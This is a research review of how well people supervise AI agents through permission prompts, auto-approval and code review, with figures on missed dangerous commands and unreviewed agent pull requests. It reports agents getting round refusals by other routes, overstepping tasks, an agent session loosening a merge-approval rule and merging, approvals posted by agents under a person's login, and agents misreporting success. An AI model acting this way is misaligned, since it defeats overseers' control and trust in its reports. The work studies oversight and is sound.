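Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its API. Of these, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending a customer an email.

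The 73% comes from Claude's reading of the context, which often contains human writing even when nobody is directing the agent. For example, an agent moderating a company's customer messages has customers' words in its context, but those customers don't control what it does. In a sample Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates can also miss human involvement, because staff at the company using an agent may review its work later, outside the records Anthropic can see.

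A person who really is involved may not be checking the agent's actions. They may have typed the task an hour earlier, or pressed "yes" without reading the request. All the testers in the approval experiment were involved, but they let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands. The 73% figure therefore cannot be used as a catch rate, or even as the share of actions that somebody looked at.

Humans were also less involved in more complex tasks. Anthropic found that a human was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

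The 0.8% rate is low, but agents take many actions. At ten actions per prompt and four prompts per session, a session has about 40 actions, so a 0.8% rate would mean about one irreversible action every three sessions. Coding sessions may well differ from the API sample, where only about half of the calls were for software engineering. Users presumably wanted most of the irreversible actions, and some of the calls came from tests with nothing real at stake. A reversible action can also do lasting damage if nobody notices it in time.

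### Active monitoring or loss of control

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore considers it unnecessary for people to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters, and it advises policymakers against requiring such approval. That requirement would also make Anthropic's product slower to use.

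The logs of Baumann and colleagues partly support this reading. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They did so about equally often whether the agent wrote some of the code or nearly all of it, so heavy delegation did not make them passive. But this pushback comes after a turn has ended, so it can fix bad code before anyone uses it but can't stop a command that has already deleted something.

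The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues suggests a more worrying interpretation. If people lose the skills needed for oversight as they hand over more work, experienced developers may come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. On this account, users turn on auto-approval because reading prompts has become tedious or pointless. They still interrupt the agent when it is visibly stuck or heading the wrong way, but may miss a harmful action that looks like normal progress.

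In a customer story that fits this account, Anthropic writes that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely. The growing use of subagents, helpers to which the main agent delegates tasks, also makes monitoring harder. Baumann and colleagues found subagents in 48% of Claude Code sessions, and a developer told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to know what subagents were really doing.

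Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, but it doesn't show that experienced users have failed to adapt.

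The interruption rate depends on both how much correction an agent needs and how closely people watch it, so a change in the rate alone does not show which of these changed. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall could mean that the agent needed less correction, that people had stopped looking, or both.

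### What developers say they do

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of careful code reviewers often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of developers who often did this was lower for any single type of action, ranging from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a familiar, low-risk request does not need much study.

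Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of activity and safeguard and found none in which developers who granted more autonomy made more use of the safeguard. One might expect such a link if experienced users were replacing approval with other forms of control. Developers who granted more autonomy were also more likely to approve requests without close review. Still, 57% of all respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, which is the behaviour Anthropic describes.

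When users do intervene, it is usually to correct how the agent is doing the task. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a poor approach (54%) or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, which may partly be because agents attempt such commands less often. The 51% figure is also relevant to pass-through rates, since changing more than requested is itself an unwanted action.

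The survey found that developers who know of incidents approve actions less carefully, but the comparison group had only 46 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the better-informed developers may have shifted attention from approving to monitoring, but their survey could not test this. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

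The sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded most of the responses. They received 583 submissions, 492 through social media and referrals and 91 through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants. They removed 122 after basic checks for duplicates, incomplete answers and bots. They then removed 251 that had taken under 13 minutes, all from social media and referrals, and seven more after reading them. One of the seven contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:", apparently pasted from a chatbot.

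Wu and colleagues set the 13-minute limit after seeing the completion times, which fell into a fast and a slow group. Many of the fast responses were probably careless or fake. But people who rush through a survey may also rush through permission prompts, so removing them could make developers look more careful than they are. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment channels, including Prolific, where the limit removed nobody.

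### How developers judge a request

Few people analyse every request in full. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they check the file that a request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or title. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. About two-thirds were less willing to approve file deletions (69.2%) or requests that did not fit the task (67.3%). Most said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or root access (56.1%), which allows control of the whole computer.

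These rules of thumb work well against requests that look out of place, but less well against an overeager agent, whose actions usually resemble part of the task. They can also conflict. Reading a configuration file is a read-only action, but the file may contain passwords that a developer would never knowingly share. It is also easier to rule out sharing sensitive data when answering a survey than to refuse an agent that has stopped halfway through a job because it lacks a token.

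Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One developer refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. These refusals would appear in a log as successful interventions, even if the agent then achieved the same unwanted result by other means.

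The interviews also suggest why people become less careful. One developer had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said they read nothing when work was due in three hours. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure, and that software should not treat it as a sign of what the user wants.

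In their survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary while it works, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and the two figures add up to 109.4%, so at least 9% chose both. These people may monitor risky jobs more closely than routine ones. The answers are self-reported and come from only 107 people, many of them recruited through professional contacts and online forums.

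### What would decide between the readings

Anthropic could help answer the question with data it already has, by following the same users over time and reporting interruptions separately for auto-approved and manual sessions. If people interrupt more after they switch to auto-approval, that would support the idea that they are replacing one form of control with another. Newer data would need careful interpretation because many users now have auto mode by default rather than by choice.

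But a higher interruption rate would not show that people stop the right actions. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing this by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the overseer notices them. They also suggest tracking whether people take longer to review more complex work. They warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge their staff, and that people may change how they work just to score well on it.

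A planted-request experiment could compare new and experienced users, each working in their usual mode. With about 200 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 10% and 20%. If experienced users on auto-approval caught at least as many unwanted actions as new users who approve each step, Anthropic's interpretation would be much better supported. If they caught fewer while interrupting more, Mitchell and colleagues would have the better explanation.

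The timing of each interruption would matter too. Deleting a folder can take less than a second, so a user who stops the agent as soon as the command appears may notice the mistake too late to prevent it.

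## Everyday users supervising an assistant that oversteps

Developers can read a shell command before approving it, though many don't. Most people who use an assistant for email, travel and shopping couldn't understand one, so the software has to describe each action in ordinary language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant that sometimes does more than they asked. Participants who approved each action separately stopped 59.6% of these oversteps, while those who first wrote their own rules stopped only 39.6%. By comparison, Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

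### The simulated day

All participants followed the same scripted day, in which the assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of those jobs, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were oversteps: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading recent bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. The day was simulated, so no participant's own money or data was at stake.

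Yan compared three designs modelled on real agent systems. The choice matters because existing designs have sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents.

In the first design, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, automated review, a model had screened each action beforehand. It let eight of the necessary actions run and referred the other ten actions to the 44 people in this group. In the third, 35 people set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule told the assistant to go ahead automatically, ask first, or never take that kind of action. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time,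 fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

The reviewing model could only allow an action or refer it to the person, and it referred all seven oversteps. Every overstep stopped in this group was therefore stopped by a person, whereas the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions itself.

| | Approving each action | Automated review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
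| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Oversteps as a share of prompts | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Oversteps approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, self-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with per-action approval remained statistically reliable after Yan applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. After random assignment ended, Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Excluding them widened the gaps to 25.0 and 19.0 points, so they did not create the result.

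The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person but did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Participants spent roughly 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds writing the rules, and the writing used up most of the time saved on prompts. The rules should save more over weeks of use, since people write them only once.

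Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. Participants allowed the call to the airport 98 times out of 109, and many may have been glad of it. Excluding the call, the catch rate under per-action approval rises to 67.6%. But participants in the rules group also approved kinds of actions that they had said, just before the task, the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where they got a prompt for one.

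### From rule to prompt to approval

The lounge pass shows how a rule could fail to stop an overstep. Before the day began, 31 of the 35 people in the rules group chose "ask" for spending money. This was sensible, because "never" would also have blocked the airport ride. In the afternoon the rule produced prompts for the ride and the travel insurance. In the evening the assistant proposed buying the $25 lounge pass, which nobody had requested. The software applied the spending rule, paused, and showed a description with the price and "Allow" and "Deny" buttons. Of the 31 people who got this prompt, 19 allowed the purchase, compared with 11 of 34 in the group that approved each action.

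Results in the other categories were similar. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 oversteps in all, seven per person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules turned the remaining 199 into prompts, of which participants approved 133 and refused 66. In total, 148 oversteps went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's explicit approval.

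Both actions in the private information category were oversteps, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked any legitimate action. Participants could not have known this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" there too. Yan concludes that "ask" may look like a cautious middle option but leaves the decision open. It does not give standing permission, because the person must still decide on each action, but it protects them no better than the decisions they make when prompted.

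It is less clear why the rules group approved more of the oversteps it saw. Part of the reason is that anyone who had chosen "never" got no prompt, so some of the strictest decisions were left out of the count. But even if all 31 automatic blocks were counted as refusals, the approval rate would be 57.8%, well above the 40.3% under per-action approval. Hurry doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the rules group took about nine seconds per prompt and the per-action group about eight. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that any request that reaches them has already passed some check, but the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so those with rules apparently did not notice that they were less well protected.

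### Why rare targets are easier to miss

Even the rules group caught nearly three times the share that Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that the testers encountered problems less often. Each saw only one dangerous command, in some sessions after 50 or more ordinary ones, whereas 7 of the 18 prompts under per-action approval were oversteps.

In visual search, the task of finding a target among other items, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted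 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts, too, can miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that about 1% of all cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had less reason to be careful in the laboratory, where no patient depended on them.

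Reviewers may miss targets because they are bad at telling them from other items (low sensitivity) or because they need a lot of evidence before objecting (a strict criterion). In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rare targets make the criterion much stricter but do not reliably change sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

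The effect was also larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without this feedback, the effect reversed, and people started counting milder cases as targets. Users of an agent seldom find out right away that an approval was wrong, so the effect may be smaller for permission prompts than these experiments suggest.

### Can rarity explain the whole gap?

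Sensitivity, written *d′*, can be calculated from two rates:

***d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that people refuse. In Yan's experiment, people who decided whether to approve each action caught 59.6% of oversteps and refused 5.9% of necessary actions, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8.

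If Anthropic's testers were just as good at telling bad requests from harmless ones and were only more reluctant to refuse, their catch rate of 13.6% would mean that they refused only about one harmless prompt in 500. If they instead refused 3%, as Claude Code users generally do, their *d′* was only about 0.8. In that case, the rarity of bad requests cannot be the whole explanation, and the testers were also worse at recognising bad requests or were not reading them. The testers' refusal rate would settle this, but it is unpublished.

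### Practice, wording and the job itself

Yan's participants had also just practised, answering eight questions before the simulated day about whether an assistant should do something automatically, ask first or never do it. Five of the questions described things the user had not asked for, such as buying an optional add-on or reading private messages, and together they closely matched six of the seven later oversteps. Almost everyone approved the seventh, the call to the airport. This fits the idea that practice helped, but the call was also the most harmless of the seven.

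Search experiments give some reason to expect a practice effect. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets later, when targets were rare. Yan gave no feedback and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, so any benefit probably came from drawing attention to what the user had asked for. That benefit may not last long in daily use. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), much of the research on remedies has found that the tendency to miss rare targets is hard to reduce.

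The wording of the prompts must have helped as well. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" states the consequence, while a coding agent's prompt may show only a command. Some descriptions of necessary actions, such as "Move an obvious promotional email to Trash", also included a reason to approve them.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the content of a prompt matters. They gave 80 volunteers two practice trials and then 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said not to share. Four groups saw different prompts:

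| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

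The last improvement could be due to chance, because the interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. But the overall fall in unsafe approvals, from 55.0% to 24.2%, is large, and it was not caused by unsafe requests being rarer in some groups, since their share was the same in every group. People took about twice as long to judge the better prompts, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of requests a day.

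Even with the barest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The people and tasks were different, but this suggests that uninformative prompts were not the only reason Anthropic's testers caught so few.

Participants also understood their role differently. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had signed up for a coding study, and the prompts interrupted their work. Studies of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails, face a similar problem. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* acknowledges that telling participants the aim of a study makes them more suspicious, and that its test set, half of which was phishing, was very unlike most inboxes.

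Attention matters too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention in a 60-person experiment, reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Yan's sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which left less time for attention to wander than a long coding session. But Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

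### What Yan's experiment can separate

Yan's experiment can show that the three permission designs, each taken as a whole, led to different results. Every participant saw the same 18 actions, answered the same practice questions and read the same descriptions, so the experiment cannot show how much rarity, practice, wording or the supervising role contributed to the high catch rates.

One comparison within the experiment bears on rarity. For one group, automated review removed eight harmless prompts, so oversteps made up 70% of the prompts people saw instead of 39%. This group caught 53.9% of oversteps, against 59.6% without the review, a difference that could easily be chance. It should have caught more if a higher share of bad requests made people more vigilant. This is weak evidence against the rarity explanation, because participants also saw the actions that had run automatically and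 may have judged the assistant by all 18 actions. Both shares are also far above the few per cent at which most search experiments find an effect of rarity.

The comparison is more informative about systems that refer only suspicious actions to a person. The model in Yan's experiment picked out every overstep, and people then approved 46.1% of them.

To test the effect of rarity alone, an experimenter could keep the wording and instructions the same, leave out the practice questions, and vary only how many harmless actions surround each overstep. With one overstep among 100 actions, each participant would provide very little data, so the experiment would need many more people than Yan's.

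### When models overstep less often

If the rarity effect carries over to permission prompts, the pass-through rate depends partly on how often the model oversteps. At the miss rates in the 2005 search experiment, 10,000 trials with targets in 10% of them would include 1,000 targets, of which 160 would be missed. With targets in 1% of trials, 30 of 100 would be missed. Making targets ten times rarer would therefore reduce misses only about fivefold.

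By the same arithmetic, if a developer made a model overstep a tenth as often, the number of oversteps that get through would fall only about fivefold, because each remaining one would be nearly twice as likely to succeed. That includes any overstep an attacker had planted.

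## Agent-written code merged without human review

An approved shell command runs at once, but code that an agent writes usually passes several checkpoints where people could, but might not, read it before anyone depends on it. In public projects in early 2026, probably between 5% and 40% of the agent-written changes that teams accepted were not read by a person first. The range is wide because public records show what people typed about a change and which buttons they pressed, but not what they read.

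### From commit to release

Developers keep shared code in a repository, usually on a platform such as GitHub. An agent saves its edits as a commit and opens a pull request, a proposal to add them to the main version of the code. People or other agents can view the changed lines in the pull request, comment on them, ask for changes or approve them. Someone then merges the pull request, and the team later releases the merged code to its users.

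| Step | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | An account, and sometimes a label naming the agent | How much of the code an agent wrote |
| Pull request | The account that opened it | Whether a person or an agent prepared it |
| Review | Comments and approvals, with account, time and version | Whether anyone read the code |
| Merge | The account that merged it, and when | Who made the decision |
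| Release | The version that went out | Whether anyone uses the changed part |

A developer can read every line of a pull request and merge it without writing a comment. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) count such a pull request as unreviewed, because its record looks the same as that of one nobody opened.

Missing reviews also matter more for agents' code than for people's, because no person may have seen an agent's unreviewed code, while a human author has at least seen their own.

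Studies can also miss agent-written code because many developers don't disclose that an agent did the work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined code that sets up servers and cloud systems, like the Terraform files in Grigorev's accident. It identified 27,842 "silent" pull requests, which didn't disclose the agent, and 10,779 that did. Projects merged 87.4% of the silent ones and 76.3% of the disclosed ones. A study that relied on disclosure would have missed 72% of the agents' pull requests.

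### Recorded reviews in 2025

Much of the research draws on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Duma and colleagues analysed its 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects (those with at least 100 GitHub stars). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by agents, and the remaining 15.9% had some visible human involvement in the review. Agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check.

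In repositories for which Duma and colleagues had both agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones, so the low overall figures don't mean that projects were more careless with agents' code than with people's. In repositories for which they had only agent pull requests, people took part in only about 10%. Much of the unreviewed code thus came from these projects, which may never have reviewed much code from anyone.

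The share of pull requests with recorded reviews also varied widely by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers the same 33,596 agent pull requests, from December 2024 to July 2025, and 4,027 human ones. Only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests had review records, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's, and the other agents fell in between. Codex accounts for 65% of the agent pull requests, so any average across agents mostly describes people who used Codex. Some of them may have looked over the code in Codex's own interface before opening the pull request, which would leave no review on GitHub.

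The two studies evidently count different things as a review. Even if Devin, Cursor and Claude Code had all matched Copilot's 51.2%, at most 22% of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's data would have review records, whereas Duma and colleagues found some review activity on 38.6%. Both figures also include rejected pull requests. Projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, the highest share of any agent, and 43% of Copilot's, the lowest. The unreviewed share was therefore probably higher among merged pull requests than among all those agents proposed.

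An agent that works under its own name faces a stricter check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories. Of the pull requests that no third party had approved, projects merged 61% of the human ones but only 12% of the agents'. The human authors usually merged theirs themselves. By these figures, about 19% of the merged agent pull requests lacked outside approval, compared with 36% of the merged human ones. One of the projects merged a deletion of code submitted under a person's name, while the same deletion stalled when a bot submitted it. An agent that works through a person's account thus gains some of the project's trust in that person.

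### More reviews, possibly thinner ones

Human review of agents' code became much more common after mid-2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the histories of 2,860 public repositories that had both agent and human pull requests. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without human review, and by February 2026, 13% did. Across all merged agent pull requests, the share without human review fell from over 50% to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

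Teams may have become more careful, but the mix of agents and projects also affects the unreviewed share. If the early months contained many Codex pull requests and the later months fewer, the share would fall even if nobody changed their habits.

The rates also varied by type of change. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. Rates for human pull requests were between 8% and 14% for every type. Agarwal and colleagues infer that projects choose what to review by how risky it seems. That is sensible up to a point, but reviewers often treat passing tests as evidence that other code works, so an unread test can make later reviews less reliable.

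The record also shows who took part in each discussion. The next figures are averages across projects for the whole period, so their no-review rate is higher than the one for February 2026:

| People in the discussion | Merged agent pull requests | Merged human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
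| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The "author" of an agent's pull request is the developer who set the agent to work. If that developer counts as an independent reader of the agent's code, 65.5% of agent pull requests had one, compared with 48% of human pull requests. If not, the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. The first count is better for judging whether anybody read the code, but a developer who only typed an instruction to fix a failing check would also appear in the discussion, perhaps without having looked at the code.

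Individual reviewers seem to have become more lenient toward agent pull requests. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev data. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Over the same months, approvals of human pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

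Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that people who had merely learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. The comments don't establish habituation, because if the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read just as closely would find less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. The approval experiment on Claude Code makes habituation plausible, but in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% of the practitioners surveyed say they demand more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones.

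This trend is compatible with the one Agarwal and colleagues report, though they present theirs as its opposite. A project can start reviewing every agent pull request while its reviewers spend less effort on each one.

### Approvals submitted by agents

A recorded approval, like a missing one, may not show whether a person reviewed the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London start-up where a team of three builds credit-analysis software with Claude Code. Manji, the technical lead, ran many agent sessions at once through a single GitHub login. From October 3, 2026, changes could be merged into the main version of the code only if an account other than the author's had approved them. Excluding routine bot updates, there were 263 merges over the next two weeks, and all of them met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent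 using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji.

A person may have read some of these 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. The team's two engineers approved the other 192 merges, but their approvals don't prove that they read the changes closely. One engineer had agents read the changes and draft the reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. This engineer reported reading much of a typical change but not every line.

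Such checking can still catch faults. The same engineer found that a test in an agent-built change failed in three of five runs, although the automated checks had passed. But Manji points out that someone who starts from an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. On another occasion, the engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

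The shared login could also change the approval rule itself, which made it an unusually broad standing grant. On September 25, an agent session exempted administrators from the rule, merged nine pull requests with its subagents, and then removed the exemption. A month earlier, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two. Manji's team later wrote down 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 existed only as text, with nothing to enforce them.

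### What developers keep

Developers often discard an agent's code before opening a pull request. In the session logs of Baumann and colleagues, first released in April 2026 and since extended to September, only 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into commits, and developers deleted about 30% of it. They also interrupted the agent or pushed back after about half of their prompts. The logs don't include sessions whose output the developer abandoned altogether, so the true survival rate is probably lower.

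Developers can do all of this without reading much code. For example, they can run a program and complain that a button doesn't work. In 41.1% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. The survival rate in those sessions was higher, at 65.0%. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have produced better code there, or the users may have looked less closely.

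Developers who don't read the code depend on the agent's own description of it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, for example by reporting success too early. These cases show that an agent's summary is a poor substitute for the code, but not how often such summaries are wrong, because they include only the errors that developers noticed.

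### Whether agents' code has more security flaws

Unread code does more damage if it is also worse code, and two studies seem to disagree about whether agents write worse code than people. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. But Kraishan found at least one security problem in only 2.9% of agent pull requests, compared with 4.6% of human ones, and none of the eight types of flaw was significantly more common in agents' code. Passwords written directly into the code were less common in agents' work, at 0.9% compared with 2.2%.

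| | Baumann and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2026 | December 2024 to July 2025 |
| Most common agent | Claude Code (69% of sessions) | Codex (59% of agent pull requests checked) |
| Detection | Semgrep's automatic selection of rules | Text patterns for eight types of flaw in three programming languages |
| Measure | Findings per 1,000 added lines | Share of pull requests with any finding |

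The two studies conflict less when each agent is considered separately. Kraishan found security problems in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, about twice the human rate, so the studies agree in direction for the agent that dominates the session logs. However, that figure is based on only 241 pull requests. Claude Code's pull requests were also much larger than people's, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52, so each had more code that could contain a flaw. Per line, Claude Code's rate was only slightly above the human rate.

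The studies also looked for different flaws. A third of the Semgrep findings came from one rule, which flags automated build steps that load outside code by a changeable label. Whoever controls the label can later swap in different code. This is a real weakness, but Kraishan's eight types do not include it.

The human rate of 0.12 may also be too low to be a fair baseline. Baumann and colleagues report an overall rate of 0.13, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits contributed no more than about 6% of the added lines. Most of the lines must have come from the other sessions, especially those where people wrote all the code. If the human-written commits included large imported or generated files, those files would have added many lines with few findings and lowered the human rate. Kraishan excluded changes of more than 5,000 added lines for a similar reason.

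Neither study compared people and agents on the same task. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that such direct comparisons of security are still rare. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched probable AI code with human code and found that the security differences depended on the programming language. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that new code can be drastically less secure when the existing code is insecure. The concern predates coding agents. Rahman and colleagues summarise a 2022 experiment with 47 participants in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it.

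The security of agent-written code varies with the agent, the language and the project, so this evidence doesn't show that it is generally less secure than human-written code. But even if agents introduce flaws no more often than people do, merging their code without review will let through flaws that a reviewer would have caught.

Projects can also undo a change after merging it. Kraishan found signs of a revert within 90 days for 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. Kraishan searched for revert-like messages on later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, so some of the reverts may have concerned other changes to that file. A low revert rate can mean that the code was good or that nobody noticed its problems.

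### How much agent code nobody reads

In February 2026, about 12% of merged agent pull requests had no recorded human review. That figure is a starting point for a rough estimate of how often public projects merge agent-written code that no person has looked through.

The low estimate is that 6% went unread, if people silently read half of those 12% and everyone who took part in a discussion had read the code.

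The high estimate assumes that nobody read the code in the 12% of merged pull requests with no human in the discussion. In about 61% of the rest, the only human was the developer who ran the agent. These make up 54% of all merges, if the average split for the whole period still held in February. If the developer commented without reading the code in half of them, that adds 27 percentage points, for a total of 39%.

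The "half" in each case is a guess. The high-end guess is deliberately pessimistic, since only about a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent. The range of 5% to 40% counts pull requests rather than lines, and it would be much higher if a pull request counted as read only when someone had read every line. It also leaves out code that developers add to a project without a pull request. Unread code is probably more common there, because no step in the process requires anyone to read it.

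Merged code is not always in use, either. At Bashi AI, 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had reached the live product by the end of the study. The range applies to code in use only if projects release changes that people have read and changes that nobody has read at the same rate.

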